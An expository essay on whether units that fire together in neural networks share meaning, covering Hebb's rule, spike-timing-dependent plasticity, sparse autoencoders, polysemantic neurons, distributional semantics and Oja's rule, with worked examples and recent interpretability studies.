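# Hebbian Coactivation as a Guide to Shared Meaning in Neural Networks

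## Hebb's rule and the units researchers try to group

Hebbian coactivation is a way of sorting the parts of a neural network by recording which of them are active together. The networks behind today's language models contain a great many small computing parts, whose roles emerge in training and are not chosen by engineers. Interpretability researchers try to work out those roles, and they often begin with coactivation, the tendency of two parts to be active on the same inputs. If two parts respond to mostly the same sentences about courtrooms, researchers guess that the parts have related meanings and group them. The usual justification is the neuroscience slogan "what fires together wires together", which condenses an idea that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949 about how connections in living brains change with use.

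### The postulate and the cell assembly

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses (spikes) down a fibre called the axon. An axon meets another cell at a synapse, and each spike that arrives at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to spike. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, wanted to know how neurons could hold a thought after its stimulus had gone. Brain injuries made the problem harder. One woman had an IQ of 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex, so a concept could hardly depend on any single cell or pathway.

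Hebb proposed that when the axon of cell A reaches cell B and A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing it", some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. He thought the most likely change was the growth of small swellings on the axon, which would enlarge its contact with B, but the rest of his theory did not depend on that detail. As Hebb acknowledged, the idea that learning alters synapses was already old. In *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*, Brown (2026) attributes the crucial ingredient in Hebb's theory to the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had described closed loops of neurons in which activity could circulate.

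Such loops are the basis of the cell assembly, a diffuse set of cells that can keep one another active briefly after a stimulus ends, once that stimulus has excited them many times. Hebb estimated that this activity lasts half a second to a second, about as long as attention stays on one thing. A series of assemblies, each helping to activate the next, forms what Hebb called a phase sequence, the physical form of a train of thought.

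According to an older tradition, two cells that are often active at the same time become associated, so that activity in one helps bring on activity in the other. This association has no direction. Hebb kept the idea but explained it through a series of directed steps. Suppose the same sight excites two cells, A and B, in the first visual area of the cortex. A sends its axon to a cell C in the next area, and C sends one back to B. The sight fires A, and A helps fire C. C's pulses reach B while B is already receiving strong input from the eye, so C helps fire B. Both synapses, A to C and C to B, meet the condition of the postulate and grow stronger. After enough repetitions, A and B no longer act independently, although neither connects directly to the other. Another cell, D, may also send its axon back to the first area but end on a cell E that this sight does not excite. D's pulses alone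 seldom fire E, so that synapse stays weak.

Hebb rejected defining an assembly as the set of cells that are all active when the right stimulus appears, because an assembly contains alternative routes that do the same work. If five pathways lead to one point, activity in any three of them might keep the system going. Two cells on alternative routes could therefore belong to the same assembly but seldom fire at the same time. Membership also changes with learning, as some cells stop firing in time with the rest and others join. Interpretability researchers use a simpler unit, the coactive group, which resembles a cell assembly less than the borrowed slogan suggests. A coactive group is a set of parts that researchers have put together because their coactivation is high.

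### Where the slogan comes from

Most accounts, including Stanford's, credit the slogan to the neurobiologist Carla Shatz. Stanford also gives her corollary, "out of sync, lose your link". Language Log's *Firing and wiring* traces one version to January 1992, when Siegrid Löwel and Wolf Singer wrote in *Science* that "neurons wire together if they fire together". Shatz's version appeared in *Scientific American* that September, though she had reportedly used it in lectures for years. The linguist who wrote the post clearly remembered hearing the phrase from a lecturer in 1966, but could find no evidence of it and decided that the memory might be false.

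Shatz was describing how the visual system develops, and the phrase summarizes that work well, but it leaves out the direction in Hebb's rule. Firing together is symmetric, because if A fires together with B, then B fires together with A. Hebb's "takes part in firing" describes an effect of one cell on another. *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström, 2012) explains why the difference matters. When two cells fire more or less simultaneously, a third factor may be driving both. When one systematically fires just before the other, it may be helping to cause the other's firing.

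A reader commenting on the Language Log post points out that "together" is vague in a second way. It can mean that two cells tend to be highly active in the same circumstances, or that their individual spikes coincide. A stimulus can make both cells highly active without making their spikes coincide.

### Which cell fires first

For a long time, experimenters worked with the symmetric reading of Hebb's rule. In 1973, physiologists showed that use can lastingly strengthen a synapse, an effect known as long-term potentiation. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* recounts that for more than twenty years, researchers did not separate the effect of the incoming signal from that of the receiving cell's own spike. In the mid-1990s, several groups began to control the timing of both and found what neuroscientists now call spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP.

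In this experiment, researchers make the sending cell fire, make the receiving cell fire a few milliseconds later, and repeat the pair many times. They then measure how strongly the sender now excites the receiver, and try the reverse order on other cells. Bi and Poo, in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, used cells from the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The synapse became persistently stronger when the receiver fired within 20 milliseconds after the sender, and persistently weaker when it fired within 20 milliseconds before.

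Modellers usually summarise the result with two exponential curves. Write Δt for the time of the receiver's spike minus the time of the sender's, and Δw for the change in the strength of the synapse:

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The positive constants A₊ and A₋ set the maximum strengthening and weakening, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically some tens of milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes widens. If A regularly fires just before B, a synapse from A to B strengthens and any synapse from B to A weakens. A count of how often the two fire together would be the same for both synapses. The strengthening half of the rule fits Hebb's wording closely, since a cell that fires after B cannot have helped to fire it. Hebb's postulate covers only increases, so the weakening half is an addition.

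It is not entirely clear how far this rule holds. In *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity rewards synchrony rather than causality*, Anisimova, van Bommel and colleagues (2022) used light to trigger spikes in slices of rat hippocampus. Because the method needs no electrodes during the pairing, they could measure the synapses three days later, whereas most experiments stop within an hour. At twenty minutes the synapses followed the standard rule. At three days, pairings 10 milliseconds apart had strengthened the synapse whichever cell had fired first, and pairings 50 milliseconds apart had left it unchanged. The weakening seen at twenty minutes had apparently been temporary. On this evidence, the slogan "fire together, wire together" may describe the lasting outcome better than the directed rule does, at least in a dish.

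Markram and colleagues had asked whether STDP occurs in the intact brain, given that most of the experiments used tissue in a dish and artificial patterns of activity. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* that irregular firing stretches the window from milliseconds to the timescales of behaviour. All these disputes are about when a synapse changes, not what a cell's activity stands for.

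### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f. The output, a = f(w·x + b), is the neuron's activation. Artificial neurons don't spike, so only the looser sense of "together" applies to them. Two neurons are coactive if both have high activations on the same inputs. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same list of numbers and pass their activations on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors, usually without any Hebbian rule. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed.

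Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so a late layer can still use what a much earlier one added. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head has its own weights for choosing which tokens to draw on. Blocks of ordinary neurons then process each token's list separately.

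The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. The model is tiny by current standards, but its 36,864 neurons form about 680 million pairs. Nobody can inspect that many pairs by hand, which is a good part of the appeal of a statistic that a computer can collect while the model processes text.

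The earliest interpretability work looked for meaning in individual neurons, an approach that *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) connects with the "grandmother cells" of neuroscience, single cells that seem to respond to one person or thing. In transformers, however, researchers have often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated meanings, such as legal citations and Korean text. A common explanation, described in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to pack them onto shared directions. The same paper found that certain neurons use negative values of the sum w·x + b to distinguish grammatical structures, which researchers will miss if they count a neuron as active only when that sum is positive.

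The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first, whose weights they leave alone. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector h, with D numbers, into a much longer list z, with K numbers; a decoder then rebuilds the original as ĥ. With the usual linear decoder,

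z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises activity in z, for instance by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that λ sets the trade-off, with a higher value giving fewer active entries and a less faithful copy. Without the penalty, the SAE could pass its input through without separating anything. Each entry of z is an SAE feature, a direction in the model's activations that is rarely active and ideally has roughly one meaning. An SAE with 32 features for every dimension of GPT-2's residual stream would have 24,576 features for a single layer.

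To learn what a feature stands for, researchers read the inputs that activate it most, or they change its activity and watch the output. Two such interventions are common. Ablation sets a part's activity to zero or some neutral value to see what changes. Steering raises or lowers the activity to push the model's output in some direction, often by adding a multiple of the feature's column of W_d to the residual stream.

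Coactivation studies cover neurons, SAE features, attention heads and weight components (the pieces into which some methods split a network's weights). Each of these is a unit, meaning any part of a network whose activity researchers can record and group.

### The heuristic

To apply the heuristic, researchers run a trained network on a large body of inputs and record the activity of its units. If two units are active on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, given how often each is active on its own, researchers treat them as members of one semantic neighbourhood, a set of units that respond to the same or closely related meanings. The title of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) combines this heuristic with a claim about causes.

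Hebb reasoned from one cell's part in firing another, in a brain that was still learning, to a prediction about the connection between them. The heuristic instead uses joint activity in a network that has stopped learning to draw a conclusion about meaning, which Hebb's postulate does not mention. One could therefore accept everything Hebb wrote about synapses and still doubt the heuristic. The heuristic could also succeed in a network that had never followed Hebb's rule. It needs a separate argument for why units that respond to the same inputs should also stand for related things.

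## Does firing on the same inputs mean sharing a meaning?

The argument from coactivation to shared meaning has three premises:

- A unit's meaning lies in the inputs that excite it.
- Units that respond to the same inputs therefore have related meanings.
- Things that occur together in text are related in meaning.

If all three claims hold, researchers can find semantic neighbourhoods by counting how often units fire together, without reading any inputs. The claim about text is needed for units that respond to different things. If two units are coactive because both respond to court rulings, we can see that they are related without a theory of language. But two units can also be coactive because one responds to judges and the other to juries, and writers tend to mention judges and juries in the same place. An idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, is used to cover this case.

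### Meaning as a set of inputs

Researchers usually judge what a unit stands for by the inputs that excite it most. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn this habit into a definition. For them a concept simply is a set of inputs, which philosophers would call its extension. "Tiger" is the set of all tiger pictures, and the concept that belongs to unit i is the set

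N_i = {x : a_i(x) > 0}

where a_i(x) is the unit's activation on input x. Whether a unit has learned "tiger" then depends on how well two sets match, which anyone can measure. On this view every unit has a concept of its own, and it looks polysemantic only when human vocabulary has no single word for the set.

Philosophers have long objected to equating a term's meaning with its extension, the set of things it applies to. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". A network could contain similar pairs. One unit might detect that a bracket is open while another predicts a closing bracket, and the two would be active on nearly the same tokens. A defender of the heuristic can reply that such meanings are at least related, which is all the heuristic requires.

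The set of inputs a neuron fires on depends on which inputs researchers happened to record, and this problem is harder to get around. Explanations of a neuron can change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. Researchers also took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in situations nobody has yet seen, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A meaning they worked out from ordinary web text may not extend to those situations.

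Similar labels don't establish that features share a meaning either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) took the SAE features whose labels contained the word "coffee" and tested them on a list of coffee terms. All of them fired on at least one token, and often on the same one. For example, every feature that fired on "cappuccino" fired only on the fragment "app". But only five fired on "macchiato". The paper argues that if two features have similar labels but very different activations, one should doubt that they refer to the same concept.

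The input that activates a feature on the fragment "app" also includes earlier tokens, which attention heads bring in. These features were therefore presumably responding to "app" in the middle of "cappuccino" and not to the word for a piece of software.

### One table for units and inputs

The inference from shared inputs to related meanings is easiest to examine in a table. Let X be an activation matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. For simplicity, an entry is 1 if the unit is active on that input and 0 if it isn't.

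| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about a murder trial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence about an appeal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence about a football match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A sentence about a trial for match-fixing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) compares either the columns or the rows, depending on the order:

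(XᵀX)_ij = Σ_n x_ni x_nj, the number of inputs on which units i and j are both active

(XXᵀ)_mn = Σ_i x_mi x_ni, the number of units that are active on both input m and input n

Here units 1 and 2 both fire on three of the inputs, while units 1 and 3 share only the sentence about match-fixing. Inputs can be compared by the units they activate: the murder trial and the appeal share two units, and the murder trial and the football match share none. The same table therefore gives neighbourhoods of both units and inputs. To get a neighbourhood of concepts, researchers can average the rows for each concept before comparing them.

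The connection is exact. Any such matrix factors as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are patterns over inputs, the columns of V are patterns over units, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength of each pattern. Because the columns of U are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, as are those of V, it follows that

XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ and XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ

so every pattern over units comes with a pattern over inputs of the same strength. In the small table, the strongest pattern gives the most weight to units 1 and 2 and, on the other side, to the three sentences about courts.

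This is the best case for the heuristic. If the court sentences belong together, and units 1 and 2 are the ones that set those sentences apart, the units very likely have something to do with courts. But this inference requires many inputs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to 2.9%. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about 286,000. Those neurons can't all share a meaning. Presumably some of them deal with grammar and others with topic or spelling, and they are active together because every token has all of these properties at once. One shared input is therefore almost no evidence that two units share a meaning. Even many shared inputs are weak evidence if both units are active most of the time.

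Reading the table by rows can also give a different impression from reading it by columns. Zhang and colleagues write f(A) for the units that are active on every input in a set A, and g(M) for the inputs that excite every unit in a set M. They prove that A lies inside g(M) exactly when M lies inside f(A). In their example, f(Tiger) contains the units N₁, N₂ and N₄, but g(N₄) contains both tigers and cars. Someone who looked only at f(Tiger) would therefore see N₄ as a tiger unit and miss that it also fires on cars.

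Comparing rows, which represent inputs, is less error-prone than comparing columns, which represent units. A tiger input excites several units, and the combination may fit only tigers even if each unit also responds to something else. A comparison between tigers and lions can therefore be right even when many of the units respond to more than one thing. A comparison between N₄ and another unit can't rely on such a combination.

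### Comparing concepts by their neurons

The most direct test of the row comparison against human judgement is *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2025). They studied three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each concept, such as "cat", they used another language model to generate sentences, half of them story-like and half factual. They then treated every neuron as a detector for distinguishing 400 sentences about the concept from 1,000 about other concepts.

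They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1. A neuron that had nothing to do with cats would score about 0.29, because 400 of the 1,400 sentences are about cats. The neurons above a threshold τ are the concept's experts, E(cat), and the similarity of two concepts is the overlap between their experts:

J(cat, dog) = |E(cat) ∩ E(dog)| / |E(cat) ∪ E(dog)|

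For comparison, they used 1,000 word pairs from MEN, a collection of pairs that people had rated. With τ at 0.5, the rank correlation between expert overlap and the human ratings was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84. The cosine similarity between the models' embeddings of the same words had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the ratings.

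The gap between 0.79 and 0.25 probably overstates the method's advantage, since the experts came from hundreds of sentences and each embedding from a single word without context. A later version, published under a new name in *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), also outperforms sentence embeddings and SAE features. That is better evidence, and it counts somewhat against the assumption that SAE features must carry meaning more cleanly than neurons do.

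The researchers also looked for hierarchies. Of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". The figure was under 1% when they paired "animal" with random concepts, and about 8% when they paired it with another coherent family, such as items of clothing. For families paired with their own category, the figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. Concepts on the same level were closer to each other than to their category. For example, "motorcycle" overlapped more with "bicycle" than with "vehicle".

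Concepts that people consider related tend to excite the same neurons. This supports the heuristic only indirectly, because the study compared rows and the heuristic compares columns. The study's results matched people's judgments best at the loosest threshold, which includes neurons that are only fair detectors of a concept. Any one of those neurons could respond to many other things without much effect on the result. The researchers also note that a sentence about cats may mention dogs. If that happens often enough, "cat" and "dog" will share experts partly because the two words appear in the same sentences.

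### Association and similarity

Discussions of the distributional hypothesis usually credit two linguists, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who had different relations in mind. Firth, who wrote the famous line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in 1957, was interested in collocation, the tendency of some words to appear side by side. He held that part of the meaning of "night" is its tendency to occur with "dark". Harris, writing in 1954, asked which words occur in the same surroundings. His example was "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which mean almost the same thing and fit into almost all the same sentences, but rarely need to appear together in one sentence.

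Firth's relation is association, or occurring together. Harris's is similarity, or being interchangeable. Coactivation measures association, while the idea of a semantic neighbourhood often suggests similarity. The two can come apart completely, as ten short sentences are enough to show:

1. A north wind blew.
2. A south wind blew.
3. They reached the north coast.
4. They reached the south coast.
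5. The doctor left the hospital.
6. The hospital called a doctor.
7. The doctor saw a patient.
8. The hospital admitted a patient.
9. The doctor yawned.
10. The hospital roof leaked.

Suppose a network has one unit for each of the words "north", "south", "wind", "coast", "doctor", "hospital", "patient", "yawned" and "roof", and ignores all other words. No sentence activates both "north" and "south", so their coactivation is zero, even though they are very close in meaning. "Doctor" and "hospital" are coactive in two sentences, even though a doctor is a person and a hospital is a building.

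The remedy is to compare the company that two units keep. Let C = XᵀX, and let c_i be unit i's list of partners, meaning row i of C without the entries for i itself and for the unit j that it is up against. The match between the two lists is

s_ij = (c_i · c_j) / (‖c_i‖ ‖c_j‖)

This measure, second-order coactivation, is high when i and j are coactive with the same third units, whether or not they are ever coactive with each other. "North" and "south" are each coactive once with "wind" and once with "coast", so their match is 1. If we exclude their coactivation with each other, "doctor" has the partners "patient" and "yawned", and "hospital" has "patient" and "roof". They share one of their two partners, so their match is 0.5.

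In real text the contrast would be weaker, because "doctor" and "hospital" also share partners such as "nurse", "surgery" and "bill". Partner lists also match as well for "north" and "south" as they would for two synonyms, so comparing them can identify words that are interchangeable in a sentence but doesn't show whether swapping them reverses its meaning.

All of this took a sentence as the input. Researchers can also ask whether two units fire on the same token, or anywhere in the same document, and the answer changes. Suppose that sentences 1 to 4 make up one document and sentences 5 to 10 another:

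| Window | "North" and "south": shared inputs | Match of partner lists | "Doctor" and "hospital": shared inputs | Match of partner lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | no partners | 0 | no partners |
| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With single tokens as inputs, each unit fires alone and has no partners to compare. Real networks also contain more general units, which help with this problem. If some unit fires on every compass direction, it will be a partner of both "north" and "south", and their similarity becomes visible again. With whole documents as inputs, the groups that come out are topics, because everything in the second document is coactive with everything else, including "yawned" and "roof". The choice of window depends on what the researcher wants to find. Documents work for topics, but a short window with partner lists is probably better for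 interchangeable meanings.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found the experts for "cat" and "dog" from separate sets of sentences, so their comparison is closer to matching partner lists than to counting shared sentences. That fits with the strong overlap between "motorcycle" and "bicycle". The human ratings can't settle the matter, because people rating pairs for MEN were asked which of two word pairs was more related, and "doctor" and "hospital" would rank high on relatedness despite their different meanings.

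### The cluster of compass directions

Researchers ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and sets the others aside as noise, on SAE features from the smallest version of GPT-2. One cluster consisted of 17 features for compass directions, including one each for "northern", "southern" and "Western". This cluster can easily be read as a success for coactivation.

However, the researchers clustered the columns of the decoder matrix W_d, the directions along which each feature writes, and measured closeness by the angle between them. They didn't use activations, so their result doesn't show which features fired together. Two features can have similar decoder columns and seldom be active at the same time. The penalty on activity even somewhat discourages the use of two features where one would do.

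The compass cluster also comes from the start of the model, before any attention head or neuron has added anything to the residual stream. At that point the stream contains little more than an embedding for the current token and a signal for its position, so the cluster mostly reflects the similarity of GPT-2's embeddings for direction words. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar surroundings, so the cluster is another example of Harris's relation, here learned in the model's weights.

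One of the other clusters held features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday", which is the same kind of similarity. Another held features for different uses of the word "side", which share a spelling more than a meaning. The algorithm also left many features out of clusters. It clustered about 35% of the features in the best layer of GPT-2, and it set aside over 90% as noise in the larger Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suspected that the compass cluster might be a single interpretable feature that the SAE had split into pieces.

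### Units with more than one meaning

So far each unit has had a single meaning. Polysemantic units cause a different kind of trouble, because relatedness no longer carries over from one pair to the next. Suppose unit B responds to legal citations and to Korean text, 100 inputs of each. Unit A responds to the same 100 legal citations, and unit C to the same 100 Korean texts. If the measure of coactivation is the cosine between columns of X, then

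cos(A, B) = 100 / √(100 × 200) ≈ 0.71

and cos(B, C) is the same, while cos(A, C) is 0. A joins B through law, B joins C through Korean, and a method that links up coactive pairs puts all three in one group. In terms of angles, A and C each lie 45 degrees from B, on opposite sides, so they are 90 degrees apart. If both values were any higher than this, A and C would have to share at least some inputs. Researchers who accept lower values have no such guarantee.

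Partner lists don't solve the problem, because the polysemantic unit B is on the lists of both A and C and makes them look alike. Association also causes the problem without polysemantic units, by forming chains such as "doctor" to "hospital" to "roof". But each link in that chain at least makes sense to a reader who knows what the units stand for.

The objection is more serious the more common such units are. In the standard example, recounted by Anthropic (2023), one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For some years, most of the field thought such neurons were typical.

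In October 2026 the consensus came under attack from one of the people who had helped to establish it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in many recent models multiply two sums together,

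a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

where g and u are two separate lists of weights. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u·x, and the two signs can go with different inputs. A neuron that seems to have two unrelated meanings may have one for each sign. Anyone who measures coactivation in such a model should therefore count max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0) as two units. Otherwise the neuron becomes a bridge between two groups for no better reason than bookkeeping.

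The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one regards as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If researchers count only strong activations, the neuron's partners will be units for the Titanic, but counting weak ones also brings in units for these related topics.

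Cammarata describes a neuron that is relevant to what counts as a single thing. It began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself" as well. This history explains the combination, but in a table of activations the neuron would still link units for a pair of letters with units for home improvement.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also from Goodfire, gives firmer numbers for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped its firings into modes by the role they played. Most neurons had one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. Short descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. The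 researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also treat the similarity of the texts that excite a neuron as a secondary question, although it is the main question for the heuristic.

Earlier in the year, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much less tidy result. Its system collects the texts that excite a neuron most, lists every plausible trigger, breaks the list into single conditions and clusters those with similar meanings. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in the layers examined of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Separating the poles probably doesn't explain the difference, because the system works from texts that produce high activations. The counting method might explain it, because the system deliberately starts with every plausible trigger and counts two clusters as two meanings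 even if Cammarata would call one an offshoot of the other. Related offshoots do the heuristic little harm, but the count doesn't show how many clusters are related.

Shone and Dunlap, whose work appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out neurons that fire on unrelated occasions, so it is weaker evidence against polysemantic neurons than it may seem. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one clear meaning, but it is still the bridge that the objection describes, because it is coactive with units for computer security in one place and with units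 for the Bible in another. An automated description of the inputs that excite it doesn't mention "John".

Architecture may also explain some of the tidiness. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons and leaves the others idle. (These "experts" are unrelated to the expert neurons for cats.) *The Expert Strikes Back*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that neurons in such models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary models. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router's sorting of the tokens, but had not yet run that check on the model from Goodfire. The objection doesn't apply to the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has promised to test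 that figure separately.

Some researchers now expect neurons to be at least as good a starting point as SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors thinks that models pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into their neurons, partly because packing them in everywhere would create too much interference.

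If Cammarata is roughly right, accidental mixtures of meanings will not explain most coactive pairs of neurons. But a few such mixtures can distort groups more than pairs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in a layer. If only 3% of them, or 92 neurons, connected unrelated meanings, a method that links every coactive pair could merge 93 separate groups into one.

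## Are units that fire together wired together?

"What fires together wires together" is literally a claim about connections, not meaning. If this were true of language models, coactive units would be parts of one mechanism, and researchers would have a reason to group them that didn't depend on any theory of language. Whether it is true depends on how a network learned its weights. Hebb's rule connects coactive units, and researchers can calculate how strongly. But nearly all language models learn by gradient descent, under which coactivation and connection are much more weakly related.

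### Weights that copy coactivation

The simplest mathematical version of Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between units i and j by the product of their activities, x_i x_j. With nothing to oppose it, this rule lets weights grow without limit. Modellers therefore often add a decay term, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size:

τ dw_ij/dt = x_i x_j − ρ w_ij

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection, τ sets how slowly it changes, and ρ sets how strongly it decays.

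Consider a recurrent circuit, in which every unit connects to every other. Suppose that outside inputs cause nearly all the activity, so that the connections inside the circuit hardly affect it, and measure each unit's activity from its own average. A weight stops changing, on average, when the strengthening and the decay balance. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over inputs, this happens at

w_ij = ⟨x_i x_j⟩ / ρ

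or, for all the weights at once, W = C/ρ, where C is the covariance matrix of the activities. The weights have become a copy of the coactivation statistics, up to a constant factor. The copy favours recent events, since the contribution of any one moment fades over a time of about τ/ρ.

In the small table of court and football sentences, units 1 and 2 are for courts and unit 3 is for football. Once we subtract the averages, the covariance of units 1 and 2 is 3/16, and that of units 1 and 3 is −1/8. With ρ = 1/4, the weight between the two court units settles at 0.75, and the weight between either court unit and the football unit settles at −0.5.

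In this circuit the slogan works in both directions, because the weights and the coactivations can each be calculated from the other. But C is symmetric, so w_ij equals w_ji, and we can't tell from the weights whether i drives j or j drives i. We can't even tell whether either unit drove the other, because the derivation assumed that the activity came from outside. Hebb's own wording is stricter than the product x_i x_j, because it requires cell A to help fire cell B.

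### A neuron that learns a principal component

Now suppose that several units feed a single neuron, whose output is y = Σ_j w_j x_j. The same rule applies to each incoming weight:

τ dw_i/dt = x_i y − ρ w_i

If we substitute the formula for y and average over inputs, the balance point becomes

ρw = Cw

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, so multiplying it by C changes its length but not its direction. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the length changes. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are also called the principal components of the data, and the one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the inputs vary most.

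Short accounts of this derivation tend to skip the fact that the equation requires ρ to equal one of the eigenvalues exactly, which a fixed decay rate would do only by luck. If ρ is larger than every eigenvalue, the weights shrink to zero. If ρ is smaller than the largest eigenvalue, the weights grow forever, but their direction gets closer and closer to that of the leading component.

Erkki Oja published a way around this in 1982. In Oja's rule, the decay depends on the neuron's own output:

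τ dw/dt = yx − y²w

The average decay rate is now wᵀCw, which rises as the weights grow, so it adjusts until it matches an eigenvalue. If we write w as a mixture of the eigenvectors, with amount a_k of the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is c_k, each amount changes at the rate (c_k − wᵀCw)/τ. The decay is the same for all of them, so the ratio a_k/a_1 shrinks at the rate (c_1 − c_k)/τ. Eventually only the component with the largest eigenvalue, c_1, is left, and the weight vector has length 1.

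In the example, a neuron that receives input from the three units ends up with weights of 0.58 on each court unit and −0.58 on the football unit (or the same weights with all signs reversed). Its output is 0.58 for the murder trial and for the appeal, −1.15 for the football match, and exactly 0 for the trial about match-fixing. The training used no topic labels. The neuron learned a contrast between courts and football because that is the main way these four inputs differ.

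The main way inputs differ isn't always useful for a network's task. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) describes an attempt to use Oja's rule for continual learning, in which a network must learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. The researchers hoped Hebbian learning would find features that distinguished the tasks. After more than a hundred experiments, they froze the Hebbian weights at their random starting values and changed nothing else. The network with frozen Hebbian weights did 1.1 percentage points better than the one with trained Hebbian weights.

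The researchers explain the failure using Oja's result that the rule finds directions of high variance, which need not separate the tasks. They extend this result to every local, stable Hebbian rule, which is too broad because some nonlinear versions find other kinds of structure. But the explanation is plausible for the rule they used.

### Shared concepts from a shared rule

Two alignment researchers who sign as Sam and Jan used Hebbian learning as the basis for a series of posts on "Hebbian" natural abstractions. The natural abstractions hypothesis, which they take from John Wentworth, is that many kinds of intelligent agent will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are in some sense already present in the world.

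Sam and Jan give the example of a person trying to explain to an AI that people value trees. The person points at some trees in a back garden, and the AI thinks the person means only those trees. The person then points at the neighbour's garden, where one of the trees turns out to be papier-mâché. People seldom have this trouble with each other, even when they grew up in different cultures. Sam and Jan suspect that this is related to how brains learn, and they suggest that an AI that formed its concepts the same way might understand much more easily what people mean by "tree". They present this as a hypothesis for later posts to support.

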